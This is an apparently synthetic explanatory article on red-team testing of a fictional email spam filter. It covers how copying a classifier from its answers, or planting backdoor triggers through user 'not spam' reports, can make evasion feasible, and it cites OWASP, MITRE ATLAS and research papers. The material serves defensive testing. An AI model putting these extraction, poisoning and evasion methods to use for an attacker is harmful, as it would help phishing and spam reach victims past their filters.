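# Testing Whether Model Extraction or Data Poisoning Makes Evasion Possible

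## What it means to combine extraction or poisoning with evasion

Spam filters, malware detectors and image classifiers are machine-learning systems that sort inputs into categories. Evasion means altering an input so that such a system, once in use, misclassifies it. For example, a spammer might reword an advertisement until it reaches the inbox. Often the spammer cannot manage this directly, because the company keeps the filter's workings secret or blocks senders who try too many variations. The spammer may do better by first building a copy of the filter to practise on (extraction) or planting messages in the data from which the filter learns (poisoning). A company that wants to know how exposed it is therefore has to test not just evasion alone but also whether extraction or poisoning would make evasion feasible, and how much each would help.

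### A spam filter with two ways in

Fernmail is a fictional company that runs email for small businesses. Its filter scores every incoming message and blocks those that score too high. Anyone can open a free test account, send mail to it and see what arrives. Users can mark messages as "spam" or "not spam", and Fernmail retrains the filter on those reports every week.

The target is the deployed system under test, in this case Fernmail's filter. Fernmail's engineers have white-box access, which means they can read all the filter's parameters. An outsider with a test account has black-box access and sees only the filter's answers. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) place a grey-box range between the two in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. A grey-box attacker might know, for example, which features of a message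 the filter counts. The taxonomy describes black-box attacks as the most practical, since the attacker needs only the interface that every customer uses. White-box tests are still useful to a defender because they show the worst case.

Model extraction means building a copy of a model from its answers to queries. At Fernmail, a spammer could mail the test account thousands of messages, note which ones arrive, and train a private filter on the results. This filter is a surrogate, a model the attacker controls and uses in place of the target to prepare inputs. The spammer has white-box access to the surrogate but still only black-box access to Fernmail's filter, and the two may disagree on the message the spammer cares about.

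Data poisoning means adding or altering training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. Suppose the spammer opens many accounts, sends them messages with an odd phrase in the footer, and reports each message as "not spam". If enough of those reports enter the weekly retraining, the filter may learn to treat the phrase as a sign of legitimate mail. It then has a backdoor, a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger, which here is the footer phrase.

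Poisoning does not always lead to evasion. Vassilev and colleagues also describe poisoning that disrupts a system for everyone, and poisoning that makes it fail on a few chosen samples, which the attacker need not alter later. They observe that backdoor attacks are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training and testing data. The spammer's planted messages, for example, only help once the spammer sends spam containing the odd phrase.

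### Finding a weakness and creating one

A copy helps an attacker find faults that the target already has. *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018), a survey built around attacks on detectors of malicious PDF files, describes evasion as exploiting specific weaknesses in a previously trained model. For example, Fernmail's filter may give too much weight to words that are common in invoices. That weakness existed before any spammer opened a test account, and the copy only helps the spammer find the words. A backdoor, by contrast, is a fault that the attacker creates through poisoning. *Input threats*, part of the Open Worldwide Application Security Project's open guide to AI security, describes the vulnerability after poisoning as a manipulated property of the model rather than a natural one.

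This difference determines how Fernmail must test each path. Extraction changes what the attacker knows but not the filter, so the tester can attack the same filter twice, once with the copy and once without it, and compare the results. The attempt without the copy is the control condition, which is the same test run without the first stage.

Poisoning changes the filter itself, so the tester needs two filters to compare. Fernmail would train one on clean reports and another on reports that include the planted messages, then send both the same spam with the same odd phrase. If the spam also gets past the clean filter, the phrase works without the poisoning. Fernmail cannot sensibly run this experiment on the live service, because success would leave a working backdoor in the filter its customers use. It needs a separate training run, which an outside tester may not have the access to do.

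More frequent retraining might also hinder an attacker who relies on a copy of the filter, since a copy made in March may be a poor guide to the filter in May. But it might help a poisoner, since each retraining is another chance to get poisoned data into the training set. This is a reason for Fernmail to test both paths on its actual update schedule.

### Early work on spam and PDF files

The idea of learning about a classifier to evade it is over twenty years old. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) objected to earlier work that assumed the attacker knew the spam filter perfectly. Their attacker could only send messages to a test account and see which ones the filter blocked. The attacker starts with an ideal sales message, which becomes less effective with every word added or obscured. They explicitly defined the attacker's goal as finding a message that passes with as few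 changes as possible, rather than building a perfect model of the filter.

Their theory covers linear filters, which add up a weight for each feature of a message and block it if the total exceeds a threshold. When each feature is either present or absent, they proved that deciding whether a given feature can affect the outcome is NP-complete, which means that no efficient general method is known. Yet they also gave an algorithm that always finds a passing message with at most twice the minimum number of changes, if all changes count equally, using a number of queries polynomial in the size of the problem. An attacker can therefore evade the filter with few changes even without a practical way to copy it fully.

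Lowd and Meek trained two linear filters, a naive Bayes model and a maximum entropy model, on 500,000 Hotmail messages that recipients had labelled by hand. They ran the attack 1,000 times on each filter with each word list. With a list of 23,000 English words, the median attack on the naive Bayes filter changed 23 words and took 261,000 queries. With a list of the 1,000 most common words, it took only 25,000 queries but changed 34 words. The maximum entropy filter was easier to evade, with medians of 12 changed words and 10,000 queries on the short list. These medians exclude runs that could not begin because swapping words between a spam message and a legitimate one did not produce the starting point the algorithm needs. This happened in 16.3% of runs for naive Bayes and 27.6% for maximum entropy.

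A mail company might well notice tens of thousands of test emails sent to disguise one advertisement. Lowd and Meek said they designed the algorithm for ease of analysis and that knowledge of the domain could cut the number considerably. They left open whether what an attacker learns about today's filter would still be useful after retraining, which is Fernmail's situation.

An attacker may not need to reverse-engineer a classifier to evade it. *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010) later described a way to search directly for an input that evades detection, without reconstructing the classifier's boundary. For linear classifiers, this search took fewer queries than the earlier reverse-engineering method. A tester who shows that evasion works with a copy of the classifier therefore hasn't yet shown that the copy was worth building.

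*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017 version of a 2013 paper) clearly presents the surrogate as a separate model on which to prepare inputs. It compares an attacker with perfect knowledge to one with limited knowledge, who knows the type of classifier and the features but has neither the trained model nor its training data. The limited attacker collects similar data from elsewhere, uses the target to label it where possible, and trains a surrogate on those labels.

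Write g(x) for the score the target gives to input x, with a score below zero counting as legitimate, and ĝ(x) for the surrogate's estimate of that score. Starting from a malicious sample x⁰, the attacker looks for the x that solves

minimise ĝ(x), subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max

where d measures how much the attacker has changed the sample and d_max is the most change allowed. Biggio and colleagues had the attacker push the score as low as possible, since a defender could catch an input that only just crosses the line by moving the threshold slightly.

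They also recognised that the search can fail by drifting into regions with little training data, where a low score on the surrogate is weak evidence of a low score on the target. So they added a term, which they called mimicry, that favours inputs resembling known legitimate samples, where the estimate is more reliable. The attacker then has to make more changes to the sample. For testing, this means a copy has to be accurate where the attack inputs lie, and good average accuracy on ordinary mail may not guarantee that.

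Their main test case, malicious PDF files, also imposed a practical limit. An attacker cannot simply remove content from such a file and can only add to it, and a low score is useless if the file cannot be built. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* (2020) reports that, with surrogate data a fifth the size of the training set, attacks on support vector machines (classifiers that separate two classes by as wide a margin as possible) were highly successful at both levels of knowledge, in as few as five modifications. It also reports that neural networks held up better against attacks without mimicry. A follow-up, *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014), used only 100 samples labelled by the target and averaged the results over five surrogates for each target, so that no single surrogate could decide the outcome.

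Poisoning has about as long a history. According to Vassilev and colleagues, the first poisoning attacks were in 2006, against a system that generated signatures for computer worms, and the first attacks on spam classification were in 2008.

### Names for combined attacks

"Combined-attack survey" is a descriptive label for a systematic check of which earlier attacks would make evasion of a given system feasible. It is not a standard term, so searching for it will turn up little. The relevant work appears under narrower names. OWASP lists five types of evasion, including "transfer attack", which is evasion prepared on a surrogate, and "evasion after data poisoning", which is the use of a backdoor.

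| Type of evasion | What the attacker has | Example at Fernmail |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge | Only the target's answers | A spammer rewords a message, mails the test account and tries again |
| Perfect-knowledge | The architecture and parameters | A former engineer works out from the filter's weights which words to change |
| Transfer attack | A similar model on which to prepare inputs | A spammer perfects a message on a private filter, then sends it |
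| Partial-knowledge | Some of the internals or training data | A spammer knows which features the filter counts |
| After data poisoning | A trigger planted through the training data | A spammer adds the odd phrase to the footer |

Evasion after data poisoning always has an earlier stage, but a transfer attack may not. OWASP's list of possible surrogates includes a similar model from another supplier, a model the attacker trained on independently collected data, and the target itself if the attacker stole or downloaded it. Only a replica built from the target's answers involves extraction.

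This affects how a tester measures the attacker's effort. OWASP lists a transfer attack as needing zero queries to the target, compared with thousands for zero-knowledge evasion. Zero is correct for the evasion stage, but it leaves out the effort of building a replica, which OWASP counts separately under "model exfiltration". Official categories also separate the stages. Vassilev and colleagues class extraction as a compromise of privacy and evasion as a violation of integrity. A team that tests each category separately could cover both without checking whether extraction makes evasion possible.

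### What recent studies leave out

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) use the broadest recent term, "attack composition", in *Amplifying Machine Learning Attacks Through Strategic Compositions*. They pair a primary attack with a support attack and classify the pairs by when the support attack helps. At the preparation stage, it supplies something before the primary attack begins. At the execution stage, the two work together, and at the evaluation stage, the support attack corrects the primary attack's results. Their toolkit, CoAT, runs such pairs on image classifiers and compares each with the primary attack alone.

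One of their pairs uses evasion to improve membership inference, which tries to determine whether an image was in a model's training data. The attacker measures how far an image has to change before the model gives it a different label, and uses that distance as an extra clue because it tends to differ between training images and others. For a ResNet18 network trained on CIFAR10, a standard set of small photographs, this raised the accuracy of membership inference from 0.664 to 0.851. The attacker had black-box access and a stand-in model trained on similar data.

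Other results from the same study show that the gain depends on how accurate the attack is without help. Information about the make-up of the training set raised the accuracy of attribute inference, which guesses a hidden trait of a sample, from 0.500 to 0.894 on ResNet18. On DenseNet121, another network trained on the same data, the same information raised accuracy only from 0.911 to 0.929. The combined figures alone would make the information seem about equally valuable in both cases.

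CoAT is of little direct help in explaining what makes evasion possible, because evasion appears in it only as a support attack and never as the goal. Liu and colleagues also excluded both of the routes available to an attacker at Fernmail. They excluded model stealing because it essentially turns a black-box model into a white-box one, which falls outside their definition of composition, though they accept that it can make many attacks more successful. They excluded training-time attacks because they consider it too strong to assume that the attacker takes part in training the victim's model.

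Stealing is left out by definition, which ignores the step a defender most needs to measure. Stealing a model gives the attacker white-box access to a copy, but inputs that fool the copy may still fail on the original. The assumption about training is strong for a company that trains once on data it collected itself, but much weaker for a filter that learns from feedback any user can submit.

*Security Evaluation of Classical Machine Learning Models* (2026), a July 2026 preprint not yet peer-reviewed, tests poisoning, evasion and extraction separately on logistic regression, linear support vector machines and random forests (classifiers that combine the votes of many decision trees). Each attack starts from a clean model, and none builds on another. Some extracted copies were close to the original, including one of a logistic regression model that gave the same answer on 96.22% of inputs,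 but the evasion tests did not use any of them. Because a random forest has no gradients for an attacker to follow, its evasion test used inputs prepared on a separately trained logistic regression model.

The preprint calls for some caution because it reports two different accuracies, 55.60% and 78.03%, for what appears to be the same evasion test on the linear support vector machine. Its most interesting result for a defender is that random forests were hard to copy, with agreement of only 52.34% on news articles under one query strategy and 73.39% under another. The experiments did not test whether a copy that poor would still be good enough to prepare successful evasions.

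## Choosing which attack paths to test

An attack path is a series of stages, each giving the attacker something the next one needs. Fernmail's engineers could think of dozens of paths through their filter but will have time to test only a few. To choose well, they need to know what harm they are worried about, what an outsider can reach, and how much effort a spammer would put in.

### Setting the scope

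The first step is to state the harmful outcome. "A message gets past the filter" is too broad, because one stray advertisement does little damage. Fernmail might instead choose "a fake invoice with a working payment link reaches a hundred customers in a day". Under this definition, a message that passes only after the spammer removes the link doesn't count as a success.

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) argue in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that threat models should describe the whole system, because real attackers want more than to fool a model. They give the example of Facebook's spam detection, which combines machine learning with other techniques in several layers. The early layers are meant to stop attacks at scale, including those that rely on many queries, and a spammer has to get past every layer to succeed.

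The next step is to list every place where an outsider can query the filter or influence its training data. *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (Bitton, Maman and colleagues, 2021) provides a useful checklist of 15 components, from the store of raw data to the service that answers queries, and 11 kinds of access to them. It distinguishes attackers who see the model's score from those who see only its decision. Fernmail's test accounts seem to reveal only decisions, but the engineers should also read the headers of delivered mail, in case the filter writes its scores there. For the training data, the engineers' list would include the "not spam" button, any outside supplier of labelled mail, and the database that holds users' reports.

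Bitton and colleagues also distinguish access from knowledge. A spammer who reads a Fernmail engineer's blog post about the filter learns something about it but gains no additional access.

The engineers then decide how capable an attacker to assume. OWASP's *AI security testing* has testers keep searching for as long as the relevant attacker would be able and willing to. Fernmail might assume a single programmer with some machine learning experience, who has two weeks and a query budget of 5,000 test messages. The budget covers the whole path, so a spammer who uses 4,000 messages to build a copy has 1,000 left for the rest.

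The number of queries alone is a poor measure of the effort an attack takes. Apruzzese and colleagues describe a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both relied only on their expertise in phishing. Fernmail should therefore record working hours as well as messages sent. Of the 88 papers on attacks and defences that Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed, only three gave a cost in money, and none measured human effort.

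Last, the engineers define which inputs are feasible, meaning an attacker could produce and submit them and they would still serve the attacker's purpose. OWASP has two criteria. The input must get past controls such as anomaly detection and human review, which limits how far it can differ from a normal one. The attacker must also be able to create it, given how the system collects its data. For example, if a system receives images straight from a low-resolution camera, an attacker has little chance of making small, precise changes to them.

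For images, testers often express the limit as a number, such as the largest change allowed to any pixel, but email needs rules specific to the domain. Fernmail could require that the payment link works, that the amount is legible, and that a customer would still take the message for an invoice. It should write these rules down before the search begins, because testers may be tempted to relax them once they find a nearly usable message. Planted reports need rules too, since they must pass any checks Fernmail runs on its training data.

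### Drawing the paths as a graph

Once the scope is settled, the engineers can draw the paths as an attack graph, which shows what an attacker needs for each stage and gains from it. Bitton and colleagues extended MulVAL, an open-source tool that builds such graphs for computer networks, to cover machine-learning systems. Their graphs contain basic facts about the system, facts the attacker can bring about, and rules that connect them. A rule applies only if all its conditions hold, and the attacker can bring about a fact if any rule leading to it applies.

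Simplified rules for Fernmail might look like this:

- *Copy of the filter*: a test account AND enough queries to train on.
- *Backdoor in the filter*: accounts that can report messages AND reports that enter the weekly retraining AND no check that removes them.
- *Fake invoice delivered*: a copy AND a feasible message that fools both the copy and the filter.
- *Fake invoice delivered*: a test account AND a direct search that succeeds within the query budget.
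- *Fake invoice delivered*: a backdoor AND a feasible message containing the trigger.

The engineers read the graph backwards from the harmful outcome. Three rules end in a delivered invoice, so blocking one of them leaves two. The graph also shows which conditions several paths share. Building a copy and searching directly both depend on the test account, so restricting test accounts would hinder them, but it would not affect a backdoor planted through ordinary customer accounts.

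Bitton and colleagues demonstrated their method on an invented company network with two paths to evasion. On the direct path, the attacker queries the prediction service until an altered input succeeds. On the poisoning path, the attacker breaks into the web server, uses it to reach the database of training data, exploits a flaw there to alter the data, and waits for the model to retrain, which happens every hour. They scored each path by multiplying the likelihood of each step and then multiplying by the impact:

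direct path: 0.6 × 0.33 ≈ 0.20

poisoning path: 0.71 × 0.61 × 0.35 × 0.66 ≈ 0.10

They concluded that the company should deal with the direct path first because poisoning, though it has the greater impact, requires the attacker to exploit more vulnerabilities.

This ranking is fragile. The worked example uses a likelihood of 0.35 for an attack with "low" performance, but the paper's equation gives 0.35 for "high" performance and 0.71 for "low". The example is more plausible, since an attack that performs poorly should be less likely to succeed. With the equation as printed, though, the poisoning path would also score about 0.20, and the two paths would tie. The scores also depend on the impact values. Poisoning gets 0.66 rather than 0.33 because it can also disrupt the service. A tester who cares only about evasion would use 0.33 for both, which reduces the poisoning path's score to about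 0.05.

The likelihoods come from broad categories such as "low" and "medium", not from attacks on the system. They can help a team decide what to test first, but they can't replace testing.

General rankings of attacks can also mislead. Bitton and colleagues asked eight experts to compare the attributes that make an attack severe, and they agreed fairly strongly (0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1). Direct evasion using only the target's decisions, evasion prepared on a surrogate, and extraction through queries were among the most severe attacks. Poisoning scored relatively low because it requires write access to the training data, but at Fernmail any customer can write to the training data by clicking a button.

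The demonstration also omits the path from extraction to evasion. Bitton and colleagues treat extraction as a threat to privacy, and their example graph covers only direct evasion and poisoning. Fernmail has to add its own rule that an attacker who has copied the model can use the copy for evasion.

### Naming the stages

Standard names make it easier to compare one team's paths with another's. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems that MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, still updates, has names for most of the stages here. Its term for a surrogate is a "proxy" model. It distinguishes a proxy trained on the target's answers ("Train Proxy via Replication") from one trained on data or models gathered elsewhere ("Train Proxy via Gathered AI Artifacts"). Using these names, Fernmail's table of paths might look like this:

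| Path | What the spammer needs | Stages in ATLAS | Where to test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct search | A test account | Craft Adversarial Data, Evade AI Model | Current filter |
| Copy, then evade | A test account and enough queries | Train Proxy via Replication, Craft Adversarial Data, Evade AI Model | Current filter |
| Independent surrogate, then evade | Labelled mail from elsewhere | Train Proxy via Gathered AI Artifacts, Craft Adversarial Data, Evade AI Model | Current filter |
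| Planted reports, then evade | Accounts whose reports enter retraining | Training Data Poisoning, Evade AI Model | Separate training run |
| Copy, planted reports, then evade | All of the above except labelled mail | Train Proxy via Replication, Training Data Poisoning, Evade AI Model | Separate training run |

The last path combines extraction with poisoning. A spammer could use the copy to work out which planted reports would have the most effect, much as the attacker in Bitton and colleagues' example uses a surrogate to design the poisoned data.

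MITRE also labels the maturity of each technique as "Feasible", "Demonstrated" or "Realized". Training Data Poisoning and Evade AI Model are both "Realized", while Train Proxy via Replication is "Demonstrated". Each label applies to a single technique, so two "Realized" labels are not evidence that anyone has combined those techniques in a real attack. MITRE adds that attackers can do some of the preparation offline, which makes it difficult to counter. A spammer could train an independent surrogate without leaving a trace in Fernmail's logs, so a lack of suspicious queries is no reason to drop that path from the table.

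### The order of OWASP's evasion test

OWASP's procedure for testing evasion includes surrogates, which makes it the closest thing to a ready-made procedure for part of this table. It has four kinds of search, in this order:

1. A *perfect-knowledge* (white-box) search uses the target's parameters to find small changes that produce a wrong answer. OWASP considers it relevant when an attacker would have complete access to the parameters and allows testers to skip it otherwise.
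2. A *zero-knowledge* (black-box) search adapts the inputs using only the target's output.
3. A *transfer attack* runs the white-box search on a surrogate and then tries the results on the target.
4. A *heuristic* attack relies on knowledge of the domain, for instance by replacing words with synonyms or by checking whether the model mistakes a red balloon on a sidewalk for a stop sign.

Each search has to stay within the feasibility criteria and the attacker's maximum effort. The system fails if any search finds a feasible input with unacceptable consequences. Its owner then has to add protections and repeat the test.

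OWASP illustrates the procedure with a model that estimates a horse's age from a photograph. The tester skips the white-box search because an attacker is very unlikely to be able to steal the model. A black-box search finds some inputs that fool the model, but most are not feasible and the rest cause only harmless errors. No existing model does a similar job, but a database of horse photographs with ages is available, and the relevant attacker is an experienced machine-learning expert with several days to work on the attack. So the tester trains a surrogate on the database and searches for inputs that fool it. Several also fool the target, and one causes a harmful error, so the system fails the test.

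Here the surrogate led to an attack path that the black-box search had not found. OWASP calls it a "model copy", but the tester trained it on a public database, so it corresponds to the independent surrogate in Fernmail's table. Limiting queries would do little to stop an attacker from building such a model. OWASP notes elsewhere that limits on access and volume lose their value when an attacker can use the same or a similar model.

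OWASP does not require testers to run the remaining searches after one succeeds. Stopping there is reasonable if they only need to know whether the system passes, since one harmful input is enough to fail it. It is less helpful for deciding what to fix. Suppose a black-box search gets a fake invoice through Fernmail's filter after 3,000 queries, and the engineers stop testing and limit each account to 100 messages a day. They have made one path harder without learning whether an independent surrogate, which needs no queries to build, would have worked just as well.

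Repeating the test after each fix would eventually expose the other paths, but only one at a time. Fernmail might then make several fixes when one change to the filter would have closed more than one path. A team that wants to know which path to close should run every search on the same set of messages, even after one has succeeded.

### What a white-box search can rule out

The white-box search is worth running even if no attacker could ever obtain the parameters. Making a copy of the filter doesn't change the filter itself. Let F be the set of feasible messages. If Fernmail's filter f blocks every message in F, an attacker can't use a copy, an independent surrogate or a direct search to find one that gets through, because none exists.

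This reasoning also gives a ceiling on the spammer's success rate when some messages can get through. Suppose Fernmail starts with 200 fake invoices, and only 30 of them can feasibly be reworded to evade the filter. The spammer cannot succeed with more than those 30, or 15%, however good the spammer's copy of the filter is. If Fernmail knew this ceiling and it was low enough, it could skip testing every path that leaves the filter unchanged.

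A search usually cannot establish the ceiling. If a white-box search finds evading versions of 30 invoices, the true number is at least 30 but could be higher. If it finds none, the search may just have been a bad one.

Many white-box searches follow the gradient, which indicates how small changes to the input would affect the model's score. Some models hide this information without being any harder to fool. For example, if a filter rounds its scores to whole numbers, most tiny changes leave the score the same, so the search has no direction to follow. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, and circumvented seven of them with techniques designed to get around hidden gradients.

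A copy may not share this flaw. A spammer who trains one without the rounding can follow its gradients to a message that might also pass the real filter. If an attack prepared on a copy succeeds with an invoice for which the white-box search found nothing, that search was too weak, and Fernmail cannot treat its result as an upper limit on what attackers can do. A failed white-box search should therefore always lead to further searches, as it does in OWASP's procedure.

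Sometimes the set of feasible messages is small enough to check completely. If a spammer can change only ten words in an invoice, and can keep each one or replace it with one of three alternatives, there are 4¹⁰ possible versions, or 1,048,576. Fernmail can run all of them through its own filter offline. If the filter blocks every one, that proves the spammer can't evade it, but only for those ten words, those alternatives and this week's filter.

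None of this limits the poisoning paths. Planted reports produce a different filter, f′, which might let through messages in F even if f blocks all of them. Even if Fernmail proved a ceiling of zero for the current filter, it would still have to test the last two paths in its table.

### Whether attackers use these paths

The best-known example of extraction followed by evasion involves an email filter much like Fernmail's. According to NIST's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, Proofpoint Email Protection put its scores in email headers. An attacker could collect these scores, build a "copy-cat" model from them, and use what they learned from the model to write emails that scored better. The flaw affected versions up to September 2019.

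PromptRiskDB's *ProofPoint Evasion*, a case record, attributes this exercise to researchers at Silent Break Security and reports that the live system did not detect their malicious emails. The case shows that this attack path can work against a commercial product, but not how much the copied model helped, because the public description gives no success rate with or without it. INCIBE's *CVE-2019-20634* (2020), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists the flaw's severity as 3.7 out of 10 (low) on one version of the standard scale and 4.3 (medium) on an older one.

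In *Zen And The Art Of Adversarial ML*, a talk at the Black Hat security conference, Pearce and Severi (2021) called building a functionally equivalent copy of a model "the most fundamental attack primitive". This is a judgement about what attackers can do, and there is much less evidence that criminals actually copy models.

Apruzzese and colleagues argue that real attackers mostly use simple tactics. They searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that stemmed from adversarial examples or relied on computing gradients. They then obtained data from a security company whose phishing detector uses deep learning. In July 2022 alone, experts had to review by hand some 9,000 samples that the detector could not classify confidently. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. In a small subset of the rest, the researchers found decades-old tricks that still worked.

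This is good evidence that simple methods work, but weaker evidence that attackers don't use sophisticated ones. The researchers looked at pages the detector was uncertain about, so their sample would have missed any page it confidently accepted. A careful attacker aims for that confident acceptance, as Biggio and colleagues' attacker did by pushing the score as low as possible. On one of their slides, Apruzzese and colleagues ask whether real attackers compute gradients and answer, "We cannot prove it (yet)."

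The argument is stronger for some systems than for others. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies it to network intrusion detectors, which are not designed for outsiders to query and whose features constrain one another. It describes blind changes, made without knowledge of the model or queries to it, as the most practical attack on these detectors. The argument is weaker for Fernmail, where any spammer can get a free account for testing.

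An attacker also doesn't need gradients to benefit from a copy. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that an attacker could try random changes and keep the best, instead of following a gradient. Trying each change on Fernmail's live filter requires a test message and risks drawing attention. An attacker with a private copy can try changes without sending any messages or being seen by Fernmail. A spammer who works entirely by trial and error might therefore still find a copy worth building.

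Apruzzese and colleagues' evidence does change the order of testing. OWASP puts heuristic attacks last and lets testers stop before reaching them, but they are the closest to what criminals seem to use. Fernmail should first give someone who knows spam well a few hours to get a fake invoice through by hand. If that works, a spammer wouldn't bother with the more elaborate paths unless they took less effort or worked more reliably than a few hours of rewording.

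## Measuring how close a copy an attacker could make

Three of the five paths in Fernmail's table begin with a surrogate. A surrogate helps the spammer more the more closely it matches Fernmail's filter on the messages the spammer wants to send. Fernmail can measure this match by building surrogates itself and comparing their outputs with the filter's.

### Where a surrogate comes from

An attacker can get a surrogate in four ways:

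- *A public model.* The spammer downloads a free spam filter. This takes no queries, but the filter may have little in common with Fernmail's.
- *A model trained on similar data.* This is the independent surrogate in Fernmail's table, which needs labelled mail from elsewhere but no queries.
- *The leaked original.* Someone steals the filter's files, either from the systems where engineers develop it or from the servers that run it. OWASP treats these as separate threats with separate controls.
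- *An extracted copy.* The spammer trains a filter on the answers from a test account.

A public model can be more similar to the target than it appears. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) point out in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* that many companies adapt their models from public ones, and that some publish a smaller version of their own model. Fernmail should therefore check what its filter was built from before ruling out public models.

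A leaked copy of the original matches the filter perfectly until the next retraining. The engineers can measure how fast the leaked copy goes out of date by running the March and May filters on the same messages and counting how often their results differ.

A surrogate trained without querying the filter also serves as a control for the extracted copy. If a copy built with 4,000 test messages matches the filter on 96% of mail, and a model trained on public data matches it on 95%, the spammer gained very little by sending the test messages.

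### What counts as a good copy

Jagielski and colleagues distinguish three goals for someone copying a model. Here, f(x) is the target's decision on input x, f̂(x) is the copy's decision, and y is the correct answer.

*Task accuracy* is the share of inputs on which the copy is correct: Pr[f̂(x) = y]

*Agreement*, which they call fidelity, is the share on which the copy gives the same answer as the target: Pr[f̂(x) = f(x)]

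*Functional equivalence* means that the two give the same answer on every possible input: f̂(x) = f(x) for all x

Accuracy and agreement differ when the target makes mistakes. Suppose Fernmail's filter wrongly delivers almost anything that mentions a purchase order number. A copy with high agreement would deliver a fake invoice containing one, as the real filter does, but a copy with high accuracy would correctly block it, so a spammer testing that copy wouldn't find the weakness.

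Whether accuracy or agreement matters more depends on the attacker's motive. A thief who wants a working spam filter without paying to develop one needs accuracy. Jagielski and colleagues argue that agreement matters more to an attacker preparing to evade the filter, because with higher agreement, more of the inputs that fool the copy will also fool the original.

Papers use different names for these measures. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) defines "extraction accuracy" as how well a copy mimics the target's predictions, which is much the same as agreement. Anyone comparing published figures should check whether "accuracy" is measured against the correct answers or the target's answers.

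Functional equivalence would give the spammer everything that white-box access gives, but it can be extremely hard to achieve. Jagielski and colleagues proved that some small neural networks take on the order of pᵏ queries to copy exactly, because they respond to only a tiny fraction of inputs, which the attacker has to find. Here p is the number of values each input feature can take, and k grows with the width of the network. With 256 brightness levels per pixel and k = 3, pᵏ is about 17 million queries.

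Even with both sets of parameters, deciding whether two neural networks are functionally equivalent is NP-hard in general, so Fernmail could not expect to check it efficiently. Exact copying is possible in special cases. Jagielski and colleagues recovered the weights of networks with a single hidden layer, but they needed the target's raw scores at very high numerical precision. A test account that shows only whether a message arrived gives an attacker far less information.

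That leaves agreement as the main measure for a tester concerned with evasion. The agreement that matters is on altered inputs, where it can be much lower than on ordinary ones. Jagielski and colleagues measured the difference with a classifier of small clothing images. They gave the copier the target's exact training set and training procedure, and varied only the randomness in training. Agreement was 93.4% on ordinary test images, 67.1% on images altered to fool the target, and 60.2% on random noise. Reusing the target's random seeds raised the figure for altered images only to 73.6%.

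*Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) cites 93.4% as the most that a copier with all this knowledge achieved. Jagielski and colleagues reached 97.61% on photographs of house numbers, so 93.4% is not a general ceiling. The more useful finding for Fernmail is the drop of 26 percentage points, to 67.1%, between ordinary and altered images. The 67.1% is not a transfer rate, because the researchers altered the images using the target rather than the copy.

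### Running an extraction test

Fernmail's engineers should start by choosing query messages that a spammer could obtain, such as old spam, public email archives and the spammer's own correspondence. They should leave out Fernmail's archive of customer mail, even though it is easily available to them, because an outsider wouldn't have it and the copy would probably be closer than any spammer could make. The engineers could run a second test with the archive to see the worst case, as long as they report the two results separately.

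Next they collect the filter's answers. They can do this offline on a frozen version of the filter, so that weekly retraining doesn't change the answers halfway through. They should record only what a spammer would see. If that is just "delivered" or "blocked", they have to keep the filter's scores out of the copy's training data.

They then train the copy with the skills and time they assume the attacker has. If the spammer would set aside some answered messages to choose between versions of the copy, those messages count towards the query budget. Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025) recommend this in their review of 47 papers on copying image classifiers, *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*.

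Finally, the engineers compare the copy with the filter on messages that weren't used to train the copy. Spam campaigns send thousands of near-identical messages, so the engineers should first remove any test messages that closely resemble the queries. Otherwise the copy will score well just by memorizing its training data. These comparisons don't count towards the query budget, because they are part of the defender's measurement, not the attack.

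One copy is not enough, because training involves chance. If two copies trained on the same answers disagree about a message, at least one of those decisions comes from chance in training rather than from anything learned about the filter. Training ten copies and checking how often they agree with one another on the fake invoices would show Fernmail how much a spammer would be relying on luck.

*Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) supports this precaution. The study extracted copies of models for tabular data, medical images and text, then created slight variations of each copy. On a set of chest X-rays, the copy agreed strongly with the target overall, but its variations gave conflicting answers on many images. The study did not test whether these conflicts affect evasion.

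### Why overall agreement misleads

Because most mail is harmless, a useless copy can still agree with the filter on almost every message. Suppose Fernmail tests its copies on 10,000 messages, of which 1% are malicious. The filter blocks 95 of the 100 malicious messages and mistakenly blocks 10 harmless ones, so it blocks 105 and delivers 9,895. A copy that answers "harmless" to everything will agree with the filter on all 9,895 delivered messages, or about 99% of the total.

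Compare it with a copy that has learned a good deal about what the filter blocks but is too strict with ordinary mail:

| | Always "harmless" | Trained copy |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on all 10,000 messages | 98.95% | 96.90% |
| Agreement on the 9,895 the filter delivers | 100% | 97.0% (9,600) |
| Agreement on the 105 the filter blocks | 0% | 85.7% (90) |

The useless copy has the highest overall agreement with the filter. Measuring agreement separately for blocked and allowed messages shows that this copy matches the filter on none of the blocked mail, which is the mail the spammer needs to understand.

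The two kinds of disagreement also affect the spammer differently. The trained copy would deliver 15 messages that the filter blocks. These errors waste the spammer's attempts, because a fake invoice that passes the copy will fail on the real filter. The copy would also block 295 messages that the filter delivers. These errors only make the spammer discard messages that would have got through, which matters less if there are plenty of other wordings to try.

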